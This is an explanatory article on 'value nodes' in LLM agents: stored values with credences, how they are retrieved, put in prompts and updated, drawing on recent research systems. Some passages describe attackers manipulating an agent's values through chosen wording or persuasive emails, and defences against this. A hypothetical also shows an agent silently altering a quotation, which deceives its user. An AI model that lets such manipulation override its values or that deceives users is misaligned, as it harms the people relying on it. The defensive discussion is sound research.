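# Value nodes in LLM agents: how stored preferences and their credences relate to action

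## What is a value node?

A value node is a moral or practical preference that an LLM agent stores in its private state as a sentence with a credence. The credence is a number from 0 to 1 that records how strongly the agent accepts the sentence. For example, an agent might hold "Protect users' private data" with a credence of 0.6. The design assumes that credences affect how the agent acts, so the agent should do more to protect private data at 0.9 than at 0.6.

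"Value node" is more a description than an established term, and decision analysts already use the phrase for something else. In an influence diagram, which is a drawing of a decision, a value node represents one component of the decision-maker's utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the decision-maker wants them. Other nodes in the diagram represent probabilities.

### LLM agents and private state

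A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and estimates, for every token in its vocabulary, how likely that token is to come next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of the input "Who directed Fight Club?". A program picks one token at random, weighted by the estimates, perhaps "David". It then adds that token to the input and runs the network again, perhaps getting "Fincher". The program repeats these steps to produce longer texts.

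An LLM agent is a program that turns such text into actions. *GABench* (2026), a benchmark for these programs, defines an agent as an autonomous system that uses an LLM to reason, plan, use tools and interact with an environment in order to complete a user's task. The program gives the model an instruction and a description of the situation. The model's output names an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the next input, and calls the model again, until the agent submits its work or reaches a step limit.

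Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, the learned numbers inside the network, and each new conversation or inference cycle starts the model in the same state, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out. An agent seems to remember what it did this morning because the program stored some text and put it back into the context, the input that the model receives. Private state is whatever the agent stores in this way that other agents cannot see.

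Some tasks are impossible for an agent that works only from the public conversation. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* for games in which the agent must pick a secret and then answer questions about it. Suppose the visible pattern is "ca_", the secret could be "cat" or "car", and the player guesses T. The rules require different replies for the two words, but the agent's probability distribution over replies is the same whichever word it picked, so it cannot match both. Models that reason privately before they reply have the same problem, because standard chat interfaces discard the hidden reasoning after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues then gave agents a private working memory with sections for goals and plans, salient facts and active inferences. The program updates this memory every turn and puts it back into the prompt, and with it the agents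 could stick to one secret.

A value does not have to be secret in that sense. A designer could write "Protect users' private data" into the prompt permanently, and the theorem would not apply to it. Private state is worth having when the value or its credence changes as the agent works, and the people and other agents it deals with should not see the change.

Deployed agents already store values as plain text. OpenClaw, a program that gives an LLM access to a person's messages, files and calendar, comes with a default file of values called *SOUL.md*. One line in it reads "Don't leak private things into shared or public spaces." According to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab, the agent reads this file at the start of every session, while long-term memory and operating rules are in separate files. The line about private things has no number beside it, so it lacks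 only a credence to be a value node.

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), which proposes criteria for evaluating agents, counts a record as part of an agent's maintained state when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. A value that is stored in a database but never enters the agent's context does not meet this criterion.

### Nodes and credences

A program can store its state as one long note or as separate statements. Each statement with its attached data is a node, and the nodes and the links between them form a graph. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts nodes by function. Some preserve an original record, such as a turn of conversation. Others hold a single extracted assertion, a summary of many observations, or an entity that matters in one domain, such as health care. An assertion can link back to the record it came from, so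 that someone can check it.

Several of these graphs include values. *STARK* (Jain, Jha and colleagues, 2026), a memory system for assistants that serve the same user over many sessions, represents preferences, constraints, goals and values as nodes. Each node has four numbers: its strength, the count of episodes that support it, a record of how often acting on it worked, and a confidence. These help an agent decide whether to act on something it has only inferred, since acting on a one-off guess is risky, while many successful episodes justify acting with confidence. The values in STARK belong to the user, so the confidence score concerns a matter of fact, namely what this user wants.

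*ID-RAG* (2025) stores the agent's own core beliefs, values, traits, preferences and goals in a graph. Before each action, the program retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the agent's working memory. Four of the same researchers later helped build what is probably the published system closest to a value node, described in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026). It represents the agent's identity as a graph of propositions outside the model. Each proposition has two opposing stances and a credence, which is a probability distribution over the two. Before the agent speaks, the program translates the credence into a plain-language description of the agent's stance and adds it to the prompt. The model chooses the agent's words but cannot set the credence itself, since every change goes through a fixed update rule.

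Akbar and colleagues tried this arrangement on one invented policy question, and their agents could only voice opinions. A value node applies it to preferences and to actions such as sending files, so success in that test is not yet evidence that value nodes work.

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street think it plausible that LLMs have credences in this sense, though they find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt the usual ways of measuring them, which are to ask the model for a percentage, to count how often it repeats an answer over many trials, or to read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". The credence in a value node avoids this dispute because it is a number that a designer or an update rule wrote in a file, where anyone with access can look it up. However, the number may not correspond to anything inside the model,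 and the model may behave as if it were far higher or lower.

### Values, facts and goals

An invented example helps show how kinds of node differ. An office agent reads files and sends mail for a company. Its private state contains two value nodes, "Protect users' private data" at 0.6 and "Finish tasks quickly" at 0.9. A manager asks it to send a customer file to an outside contractor. The agent can send the file immediately and unchanged, or first remove the personal details, which takes longer.

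The same private state may contain a factual node, such as "This file contains addresses" with a credence of 0.8. The agent can check this by opening the file, after which the credence should move close to 0 or 1. The file's contents can't settle in the same way whether to protect private data, but they do determine whether that value applies. If the file holds only product codes, the agent can send it without going against the privacy value, whatever credence that value has.

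"Get the customer file to the contractor today" is a goal. It describes a state of affairs that the agent can bring about, and it lapses once the agent has done so. A plan is the list of steps towards the goal: open the file, delete the address column, attach the result, send. "Protect users' private data" is a value. It still applies after the file is sent, and it constrains how the agent pursues both this goal and later ones.

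A good test of whether a statement is a goal or a value is whether the agent could ever truthfully report it as done. How long the statement stays relevant is a rougher guide, because some goals last for years. *PGMem* (2026), another graph memory, keeps short-term signals such as a user's current goal or constraint in "State" nodes and enduring preferences, values and habits in "Trait" nodes. But it also files current preferences under "State", so it stores a passing wish for speed and a settled taste for speed in different types of node.

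### The belief-desire-intention model

Designs for artificial agents included a place for values long before LLMs. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman formulated a theory of practical reasoning that became the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*. In the model, beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires motivate it, and intentions are what it has decided to pursue. On Bratman's account, the intention directly causes the action.

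Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, count an agent's "goals, preferences, and values" among its desires. In their account, the agent first takes in percepts, which for the office agent are the manager's message and the contents of the file. A belief revision function merges these with its existing beliefs and keeps them logically consistent. The agent then generates desires based on its beliefs and current intentions, and a filter keeps those it can realistically achieve. These become intentions, which determine the plan it carries out. Beliefs must be consistent with each other, and so must intentions, but desires may conflict. A BDI version of the office agent could therefore want both privacy and speed, as long as it arrived at a consistent intention, such as to remove the details and then send the file.

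Decision theory makes a similar distinction between credences, which represent what an agent believes, and utilities, which represent what it wants. Keeling and Street note that credences, as normally understood, explain behaviour only alongside utilities. For example, an agent that is 95% sure a file contains addresses has no reason to do anything about them unless it also cares who sees them. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) uses medical diagnosis problems to test whether LLMs have both coherent beliefs and stable preferences.

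A value node stores a desire in the format of a belief. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes an agent loop in which the plan at step *t* is $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$, where $b_t$ is the agent's belief state and $g$ is its goal. "Protect users' private data", with a credence of 0.6, would be stored in $b_t$ alongside "This file contains addresses", but it functions more like $g$ because it is meant to make some plans better than others.

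As a result, a routine that keeps beliefs consistent might treat the tension between privacy and speed as a contradiction and lower one credence to make room for the other. That would be a mistake, because the two values support the same action for any file without personal details and conflict only in particular cases. The credences of 0.6 and 0.9 also do not have to add up to 1, because they belong to separate statements that the agent can accept together. It is less clear what should change these credences. Opening the file provides evidence about addresses, but it is not obvious what counts as evidence about a value, or whether a contractor's complaint about delays should count at all. The agent also no longer has a separate component that turns desires into intentions. The model receives the values, the facts and the request as text and produces an action.

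Agiollo and Omicini object to this last tendency in LLM agents generally. Following Alessandro Ricci and colleagues, they call it "eliminativism", meaning that designers drop notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary once they have a capable model. They accept that it may do no harm in simple systems with few agents, but hold that it weakens the engineering of larger ones. However, a single format has advantages. One routine can store, revise and log every node, and a link can join "This file contains addresses" to "Protect users' private data", so that retrieving the fact also retrieves the value. People are also unsure about values as well as facts, and a design that puts no number on values has no obvious way to record that uncertainty.

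### What the number means, should do and does

The design is based on the assumption that raising the office agent's privacy credence from 0.6 to 0.8, with everything else unchanged, will make the agent act on privacy more. This is imprecise, because "more" could mean that the agent removes personal details in a larger share of cases, removes more of them each time, or accepts a longer delay to do it. The assumption also combines three questions that need separate answers.

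A credence of 0.6 in a value node about protecting private data could be the probability that doing so is the right principle, or a measure of how firmly the agent is committed to it. Either way, it differs from importance, which is how much a value counts against others if the agent accepts it.

Defining a value node doesn't settle how an agent should use its credence. A designer might have the agent follow whichever value has the higher credence, in which case 0.9 beats 0.6 and the agent sends the file unchanged. Another might have it remove the details in 60% of such cases. A third might reason that a leak is far worse than an hour's delay, so 0.6 is ample reason to remove the details every time. The same stored credences can therefore lead the agent to send the contractor different files, depending on the rule.

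Experiments are needed to find out how the number affects the model's actions. The model receives "0.6", or a phrase that stands for it, among much other text, and training has already given it tendencies in how it handles personal data. It might remove the personal details in nearly every run, whether the number is 0.2 or 0.9. It might send the file unchanged whenever the manager's message contains the word "urgent". It might also rank privacy above speed when asked and then send the addresses anyway, a mismatch known as the value-action gap.

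## How do agents store a value, update its credence and use it in a choice?

To build an agent with value nodes, a designer writes each value as a sentence and gives it an initial credence. When a request arrives, the agent retrieves the relevant nodes and uses them to choose an action. It then observes the result and updates the credences before the next request.

Researchers have built most of these steps, but usually for opinions or facts rather than values. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stores a debating agent's opinion on one proposition and revises it as arguments come in. The belief layer of Akbar and colleagues also stores opinions. In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave models graphs of facts about a card game. Of the systems here, only the one in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven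 Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) was designed around values. Its numbers represent how much a simulated person cares about something, but nothing in it represents doubt about whether a value is right.

### Writing the value and setting its first credence

Akbar and colleagues' design needs two opposing statements for every credence, and any credence one gains is taken from the other. In their experiment, residents of a fictional town discussed transport, and the statements were "expand rail" and "keep roads". This suits a choice between two policies, but it could cause problems for the office agent. If its designer paired "Protect users' private data" with "Finish tasks quickly", every complaint about delays would automatically make the agent less sure about privacy. It would be better to pair each value with its own denial, such as "Users' private data needs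 no protection", and to give speed a separate node.

A designer could also record which value takes priority and leave out credences. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) represents a model's priorities as a graph whose nodes are values and instructions. An arrow runs from one node to another if the model prioritizes the first when choosing between them, for example justice over sustainability. An arrow's direction can change with the context. An arrow from privacy to speed would settle the office agent's choice about the customer file, which credences of 0.6 and 0.9 do not. But it could not represent an agent that only half accepts the privacy value.

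If the designer uses a credence, the program needs both a starting value, such as 0.6, and a measure of how easily that value should move. Akbar and colleagues set both with two starting counts, one for each statement. Counts of 2.4 for privacy and 1.6 against it give a credence of 2.4/4, or 0.6. Counts of 24 and 16 also give 0.6, but a single new observation then changes it much less. Yang and colleagues' program can instead calculate its starting opinion from a set of "seed" arguments, up to ten in their debates, so people can inspect the reasons behind it.

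Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing more than this. Each node in their design has five parts:

$$b_i = (v_i, u_i, e_i, s_i, r_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the strength of the belief, $u_i$ the uncertainty about it, $e_i$ a record of the evidence, $s_i$ the reliability of the source, and $r_i$ a score for how easily the belief can be manipulated. They intend this for commitments based on evidence, such as whether an investment is risky. For the privacy value, the evidence record might contain only "the designer wrote this". Even that would help someone who later finds that the credence has fallen to 0.3 and wants to know why.

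### Retrieving the relevant nodes

The manager's message, "Send this file to the contractor today", contains nothing about privacy, so a search for nodes with similar wording might find the speed value and miss the privacy value. The privacy credence would then have no effect, whether it was 0.6 or 0.99. One remedy is a link from "This file contains addresses" to the privacy value. When there are only a few values, the program can supply all of them every time. Zhang and colleagues do this with ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including security, hedonism and benevolence.

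Retrieval can also bias an agent towards what it already accepts. An agent that looked up only the arguments on its own side would find its view confirmed every time. Yang and colleagues' program therefore supplies arguments from both sides, in proportion to how many it holds on each. If it holds six arguments for a proposition and four against, and has room for five, it supplies the three strongest in favour and the two strongest against.

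Li and colleagues propose that an agent use only the part of its graph that the current context activates. They note that an attacker could exploit this by choosing words that activate a vulnerable belief the agent was not attending to. The contractor, for example, might write at length about loyalty to partners to activate a loyalty value and displace privacy.

### Putting the credence in the prompt

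A retrieved node can influence the choice in three ways. The program can describe the node in the prompt, a separate component can score the model's proposed actions against it, or the node can restrict which actions the model may choose.

The simplest way to use a credence in a choice is to describe it in the prompt, and both systems for opinions do this. Akbar and colleagues translate the credence into one of nine phrases, from "completely opposed to rail expansion and fully committed to roads" to "completely committed to rail expansion", and leave the number out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues use ten levels. This rounding is awkward for value nodes. Akbar and colleagues' top phrase covers everything from 0.90 upwards, so agents at 0.91 and 0.99 receive the same prompt, but a move from 0.55 to 0.56 changes the wording from "genuinely torn and balanced" to a definite leaning.

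The descriptions affect what models write. Yang and colleagues set the opinion to 21 positions on each of ten propositions and generated three responses at each position. A second LLM, which did not see the assigned position, then rated how strongly each response supported the proposition. The ratings correlated with the assigned positions at 0.96 but were slightly less extreme. Akbar and colleagues asked their agents to report their opinions separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and these reports correlated with the stored credences at 0.98 or higher for all four models.

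However, in both experiments the model only had to express an opinion, and agreeing with a sentence about privacy is easier than delaying a task to protect privacy.

Zhang and colleagues put value scores in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o to play an IT worker with a score of 0.9 for self-direction and a score for hedonism that they varied between 0.2 and 0.6. After a long day at a desk and a lot of junk food, the worker could go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep or meet friends at a bar. In 100 trials, the model chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or below, and 93% of the time when it was 0.6.

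They take this as a sign that the model rigidly fixes on the dominant value. That may be right, but self-direction had the higher score throughout, so a model that sensibly followed the higher score would have behaved the same way. A better test would have raised hedonism's score above 0.9 to see whether the choice changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model uses its values better when it thinks about them for longer. They had GPT-4o-mini play real people for whom they had records of reviews, online comments and movements. In each round of reasoning, the model proposed two alternatives to its current action, scored all three for how well they fitted the person's values, and kept the best one. The researchers then used an automatic tool to estimate which values the results expressed, and compared the variety across the simulated population with the variety among the real people.

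Without extra reasoning, the simulated population was about as varied as the real one, at 107% of the human level. One round of reasoning reduced this to 76%, and eight rounds reduced it to 51%. After eight rounds, the simulated people hardly differed in benevolence and universalism, but they still varied more than real people in security, conformity and tradition. The average scores also became more extreme, but only by about 0.09 on a scale from -1 to 1.

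Four extra rounds of reasoning raised accuracy in predicting individuals' star ratings from 36% to 42%, but lowered accuracy in predicting the attitude of their comments from 38% to 31%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated reasoning simplifies a person's values into a caricature.

An office agent does not need to be as varied as a human population, and one that always removed personal details might be a good one. The result is still a problem for the credence, because if deliberation pushes every value towards full support or full opposition, an agent with a credence of 0.6 may act like one with a credence of 0.9.

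### Checking the proposed actions separately

In that experiment, the same model proposed the actions and judged them. The Context-Value-Action architecture gives the second job to a separate model, called a verifier. A language model first proposes several actions, using the context and the person's values. For each action $a_i$, the verifier calculates a score

$$s_i = f_{\text{ver}}(a_i, C, V)$$

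where $C$ is the context and $V$ is the set of value scores. The program then carries out the action with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier on records of what people actually did, from a collection of 1.1 million reviews, comments and visits by 15,571 users.

The full system predicted star ratings correctly 47% of the time, and its population was within about 1% of the human level of variety. Some of this improvement came from training the proposing model on human data, which the prompted agents did not have, so comparing the trained model with and without the verifier is a fairer test of the verifier. Adding it raised accuracy from 43% to 47% on ratings and from 23% to 32% on the next place a person would visit, but only from 52% to 53% on comments. The verifier had its largest effect on variety, because without it the simulated population was 28% more varied than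 the real one.

For the office agent, the model might propose sending the file unchanged, removing the addresses first, or asking the manager. A verifier could score each action against the privacy and speed values, unaffected by the model's explanation of why the rules don't apply today. It could choose only among the proposed actions, so it wouldn't help if the model never proposed removing the addresses.

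The larger difficulty is getting the scores. Zhang and colleagues' verifier learned which actions go with which values in people, and it is designed to pick the action a particular person would take. The office agent has to choose what to do when its credence in a value is only 60%, and it cannot learn how to do that from records of restaurant reviews and city trips. Its designer would have to write a rule for weighing uncertain values or find examples in which someone had already weighed them well.

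### Limiting the available actions

Sun and colleagues compared ways of connecting a stored graph to a model's choices. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The graphs represented what each player knew about the cards and what each player thought the others knew. In some tests, a planning program used the graph to simulate possible moves and produced a ranked shortlist of three.

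The models faced six positions. In five of them, they nearly always chose correctly, with or without a graph. In the sixth, the right move is to wait, although a partner's hint looks like a signal to play a card at once. The table gives the percentage of correct moves in this sixth position.

| Model | No graph | Graph in the prompt | Shortlist, model may ignore it | Shortlist, model must choose from it |
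|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10% | 80% | 100% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 20% | about 20% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Putting the graph in the prompt greatly helped Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite but made no difference to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a compulsory shortlist, the stronger model's accuracy rose from about 20% to 100%. When Sun and colleagues replaced the planner's list with a random one, that model never chose correctly in this position, so the improvement came from the planner's ranking and reasons rather than from having fewer options.

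Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly when it had to use the planner's shortlist, but when it was free to ignore the list, it overrode the planner's correct advice in 18 of 20 trials. The two Gemini models almost never did this, which Sun and colleagues call "Planner Defiance". Llama had accepted the same kind of information when the prompt presented it as a description of the game, and Sun and colleagues suggest that models treat facts and recommendations differently. If so, an agent might respond differently to "Users' private data must be protected" and "It is recommended that you protect users' private data", even if both had the same credence.

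They also tried to reduce the overrides. Widening the gap between the scores of the good and bad moves had no effect. Labelling the bad move as not recommended made the model choose it every time. Explaining why waiting was correct reduced overrides from 80% to 40%, but each version had only five trials, so the difference is two trials.

Other numbers in the study need similar caution. If Sun and colleagues divided their trials evenly, the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a graph in the prompt and with a compulsory shortlist each come from about five trials. The graph's summary of the difficult position also included "Do not play card 3", which nearly states the answer, so the weaker model may have followed an instruction without understanding its partner. In complete games, the evidence that the graph helped was weaker. Llama's average score rose from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 25, a difference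 that could easily be due to chance, although its games lasted 61% longer.

A compulsory shortlist can also allow a bad choice. Sun and colleagues ran Qwen3 235B without written reasoning, and it failed in the difficult position under every arrangement, so the compulsory shortlist must have included a wrong move. To rule out an action, the program has to remove it from the list.

A designer could do that for the office agent by having the program remove the option "send unchanged" whenever the file contains addresses and the privacy credence is above 0.5. Neither the model's own reasoning nor the manager's arguments could then lead it to send the file unchanged. But the credence would have the same effect at 0.51 as at 0.99. And if the factual node about addresses were wrong, the rule might block a harmless file or let a sensitive one through.

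Another reason to be careful about applying the Hanabi results to values is that the rules of the game determine which moves are good, so the planner can rank them by simulating what happens next. Simulating the office agent's options might show that one takes an hour longer and another exposes 300 addresses, but the planner would need a separate rule to decide which of these is worse.

### Updating the credence

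After the agent acts, it may need to change its credences, for example because the contractor complains about the delay or a colleague explains why the addresses should never have been in the file. One option is to ask the LLM to revise the credence itself. Yang et al. and Akbar et al. instead use fixed formulas, so that someone can check afterwards why a credence changed.

Yang and colleagues' rule works with odds. The odds of a statement are its credence divided by one minus its credence, so a credence of 0.7 has odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The natural logarithm of this, the log-odds, is 0.85. The program calculates the log-odds $L$ of a proposition by adding up all the arguments it currently accepts:

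$$L = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i \gamma_i), \qquad S = 2\sigma(L) - 1$$

For each argument, $p_i$ is +1 if it supports the proposition and -1 if it opposes it, and $s_i$ is its strength from 0 to 1. The weight $\gamma_i$ equals $a$, called prior anchoring, for seed arguments and $u$, called evidence uptake, for later ones. The function $\sigma(L) = 1/(1+e^{-L})$ converts the log-odds $L$ into a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as a credence. Yang and colleagues then rescale this number to an opinion $S$ between -1 and 1.

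Suppose the office agent's privacy credence is 0.7, and it accepts a supporting argument with strength 0.8. If uptake is 0.5, the argument adds $\ln(1 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = \ln 1.4$, or about 0.34, to the log-odds. This raises them from 0.85 to 1.18, and the new credence is about 0.77. A simpler rule that added strength times uptake directly would add 0.4 and give a credence of 0.78.

This argument multiplies the odds by 1.4, and an equally strong argument against privacy would cancel it out by dividing them by 1.4. An agent that starts with a credence of 0.6 would need three separate arguments of this strength to reach 0.8. Even a perfect argument with an uptake of 1 can only double the odds.

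The choice of uptake can affect an agent's final credence more than the arguments do. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, agents began with strong support for compulsory voting, equivalent to a credence of about 0.96, and debated a fixed opponent for 15 rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, agents ended at about 0.91 when uptake was 0.2 and about 0.26 when it was 1. The arguments don't determine which of these settings is right.

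The credence also depends on how the program counts arguments. If someone repeats a point, the program keeps only the stronger version, and in a controlled test, three or five repetitions had no more effect than one. But the program also splits long messages into separate claims, about six per message in one comparison, so a contractor who writes a long email with six distinct complaints can move the credence further than one who makes a single good point.

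An earlier version of the program had a different bug. When a stronger argument replaced a weaker one, the program left the old argument's contribution in the total and never added the new one's, so the credence no longer matched the arguments on file. The current version avoids this by recalculating the total from the list of arguments.

Akbar and colleagues' rule keeps two counts, $\alpha$ for a statement and $\beta$ for its opposite, and the credence is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When the agent hears a comment, an LLM called the appraiser reads it and gives a number $e$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favours the first statement. The counts then change as follows:

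$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \gamma\alpha + (1-\gamma)\alpha_0 + we$$

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \gamma\beta + (1-\gamma)\beta_0 + w(1-e)$$

The starting counts are $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, and the larger their sum $\kappa$, the less each comment changes the agent's credence. In the experiments, each comment has a weight $w$ of 1 and the forgetting factor $\gamma$ is 0.7. With each new comment, the program therefore keeps 70% of each old count and adds 30% of the starting count. This reduces the influence of earlier comments by 30% each time, while the starting counts keep theirs.

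Suppose the privacy credence is 0.6 and the contractor's complaint gets an $e$ of 0.1. If $\kappa$ is 4, the counts go from 2.4 and 1.6 to 2.5 and 2.5, and the credence falls to 0.50. If $\kappa$ is 16, it falls only to 0.57.

Forgetting also limits how far the complaints can lower the credence. If the contractor kept sending messages like this forever, the credence would settle at about 0.37 with $\kappa$ at 4 and 0.51 with $\kappa$ at 16. Without forgetting, it would eventually approach 0.1 in both cases. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, enough separate arguments can bring a credence as close to 0 as you like.

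The two rules can move a credence in opposite directions. Suppose an agent has a privacy credence of 0.9 and a colleague offers mild support for privacy, with an $e$ of 0.7. With $\kappa$ at 4, Akbar and colleagues' rule lowers the credence to 0.86, because it treats the comment as a report of someone else's opinion and moves the agent towards it. This makes sense in a simulation of how people influence each other. Yang and colleagues' rule would raise the credence, because it treats the comment as a reason, and any new supporting argument counts in favour. A value node needs a rule like Yang and colleagues' if the agent is supposed to respond to reasons, and one like Akbar and colleagues' if it is supposed to reflect the opinions of the people around it.

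Even when a fixed formula updates the agents' credences, an LLM still influences them because it reads the messages. In Akbar and colleagues' experiment, claude-sonnet-4-6 wrote and read the comments, and a speaker's credence of 0.35 reached the listeners as 0.24. These small errors built up among easily persuaded agents, whose opinions averaged 0.50 at the start but converged on 0.15 with that model and 0.01 with Llama-4-Scout. More stubborn agents stayed close to the theoretical prediction. Logging every update made the drift visible but did not prevent it.

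### What could count as evidence for a value?

Yang and colleagues' program accepts almost anything persuasive as evidence, including anecdotes, rhetorical questions and personal feelings. This is reasonable for simulating debates, because people do respond to such things. The program can judge an argument's strength with a classifier trained on people's ratings of argument quality. In a test on similar arguments, the classifier's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.09 for scores assigned by an LLM. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a rating of an argument's quality does not establish how much the argument should change anyone's mind.

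The rule is also an unreliable guide to how much people actually change their minds. Yang and colleagues applied it to records of 2,495 people who had discussed controversial topics online. More than half, 1,379, ended with the opinion they started with. Among those who changed, 542 moved in the direction of the arguments they had received and 400 moved the other way. On a scale from -1 to 1, the rule's predictions of everyone's final opinion had a typical error of 0.47, only slightly better than the 0.49 from assuming that nobody changed.

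Mistakes in updating are more serious for a value than for a fact, because they are harder to discover. If persuasive emails wrongly lower the office agent's privacy credence to 0.2, there is no file it can open to find the mistake. Li and colleagues propose a check that might help, called a Cognitive Firewall. It blocks a change to a belief when the change is large, the evidence for it is weak, and it relies on something that makes the agent easy to manipulate. In one of their examples, an assistant tells a user that a financial loss is really an investment in the user's identity. The firewall would test whether flattery caused the change in belief by checking whether a neutral rewording of the claim changes the belief as much.

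They report that in an early test of 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time, and agents with a prototype of the firewall never did. In another early test, of deception involving images and text, the prototype reduced the share of unsafe outcomes from 68% to 8%, according to an LLM judge. Neither test involved an agent revising its own values.

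The firewall requires verifiable evidence, which moral arguments seldom have. If applied strictly to values, it would block nearly every change to the privacy credence, including changes in response to good arguments. Some designers may want the agent to learn about facts while its values stay fixed, but a credence that never changes could just as well be part of the permanent prompt.

Much apparent evidence about a value is evidence about facts. If a file leaks and a customer is harassed at home, the agent learns that leaks happen and can do serious harm. It should take more care over private data, even if its credence in the privacy value stays at 0.6. The contractor's complaint shows that delays annoy the contractor, which the agent can record in a factual node. Updating the value as well would count the same event twice.

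Some cases are harder to reduce to facts. The company's data protection officer might instruct the agent to treat privacy as more important from now on, or a colleague might argue that the agent already accepts a principle that implies this. Whether either should change the credence depends on what the 0.6 measures.

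## What does a credence in a value measure?

Suppose the data protection officer tells the office agent to treat privacy as more important from now on. The agent's designer has to decide what the 0.6 on the privacy node stands for before the agent can respond. If it stands for importance, the instruction is a reason to raise the number. If it is the probability that protecting private data is the right principle, the instruction matters only as far as the officer is a good judge of that. If it measures how hard the value should be to change, the instruction gives no reason to change the number.

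### Five readings of 0.9

An agent might have two value nodes with a credence of 0.9, "Use metric units" and "Do not deceive the user". In the file they look equally well established. The table lists five things the credence could mean.

| What 0.9 measures | "Use metric units" | "Do not deceive the user" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the value is correct | Metric is very probably the right convention here | Deceiving the user is very probably wrong |
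| Importance | Units matter more than almost anything else | Honesty matters more than almost anything else |
| Strength of desire | The agent badly wants to convert measurements | The agent badly wants to be honest |
| Resistance to revision | It takes a lot to make the agent switch units | It takes a lot to make the agent accept deception |
| Prediction of action | The agent will use metric nine times out of ten | The agent will deceive the user one time in ten |

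Suppose an agent stores two values, using metric units and not deceiving the user, each with a credence of 0.9. A user asks it for an exact quotation from a supplier's data sheet, which gives the width of a pipe as 2 inches. The agent could write 5.08 centimetres in the quotation without mentioning the conversion, which would satisfy the first value but deceive the user. If 0.9 measures importance, the two values matter equally, which is absurd, and the designer should have given metric units something like 0.02. If it measures the probability that the value is correct, both can reasonably stay at 0.9, but the numbers don't help the agent choose.

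The nodes should also differ in how strongly they resist revision. When a user mentions that their workshop uses inches, the agent should switch from metric at once, however sure it was about metric before. It should be much harder to persuade the agent to deceive someone.

If a credence of 0.9 predicts that an agent will follow a value 90% of the time, that rate is decent for a preference about units but alarming for honesty. A designer who is 90% sure that deception is wrong does not want the agent to lie 10% of the time.

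Strength of desire is close to importance, but people can judge that something matters a great deal and still hardly want to do it. An agent could have the same problem if training made its model tend to write inches regardless of the importance stored in the node for metric units.

### Certitude, importance and robustness

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in human judgement. Smith's *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2004, first published 2002) starts from the fact that judging an action desirable is partly like believing and partly like desiring. A person can hold the judgement with more or less confidence and on better or worse grounds, as with a belief, but the judgement can also lead a rational person to act without a further desire.

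Smith's argument uses three ways in which evaluative judgements vary, which Lenman (2003) sets out in a reply, *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*. Certitude is how confident someone is in the judgement. Importance is how desirable they think the thing is compared with other things. Robustness is how stable their confidence is as new information comes in.

In *Metaethical Implications*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use examples to show that the amount of value someone attributes to a thing, their certitude about it, and the robustness of that certitude can vary independently. Someone might doubt that an autonomous life has great value in itself, but be quite sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. Someone else might swing between strong moral opinions depending on which newspaper they read, which gives them high certitude with low robustness. A third person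 might doubt that insects have moral rights, look into it, and end up with the same credence, though it would now take more to change it.

Smith was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are desires or desire-like states rather than beliefs. A desire has a strength, which can be stable or unstable over time. That strength can represent either importance or certitude, but not both, and the desire has nothing else to represent the other.

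A value node with one number has the same problem, and it also doesn't record stability. Akbar and colleagues' two counts would record stability but not importance.

One non-cognitivist response appeals to desires about desires. Importance is how strongly a person wants to keep a promise, and certitude is how strongly they want to have that desire. Smith objects that the two roles could just as well be swapped. He also argues that a strong desire about one's desires would always defeat a weak one, regardless of importance. In practice, slight confidence in something hugely important sometimes, but not always, rightly outweighs great confidence in something minor. MacAskill and colleagues point out that credences stop at 1, while desires have no obvious maximum. They also imagine a demon who will hurt your family unless you want to keep all your promises. You would then badly want to have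 that desire, without becoming any surer that you ought to keep them all.

Lenman's own reply is more useful to a designer. He suggests that when we wonder whether something is right, we wonder whether an improved version of ourselves, for example one who was very clever and knew all the facts, would want us to do it. On his account, certitude is our confidence that this improved self would want it, and importance is how strongly they would want it. Our actual desires are separate from both, so we can fail to do what we judge best.

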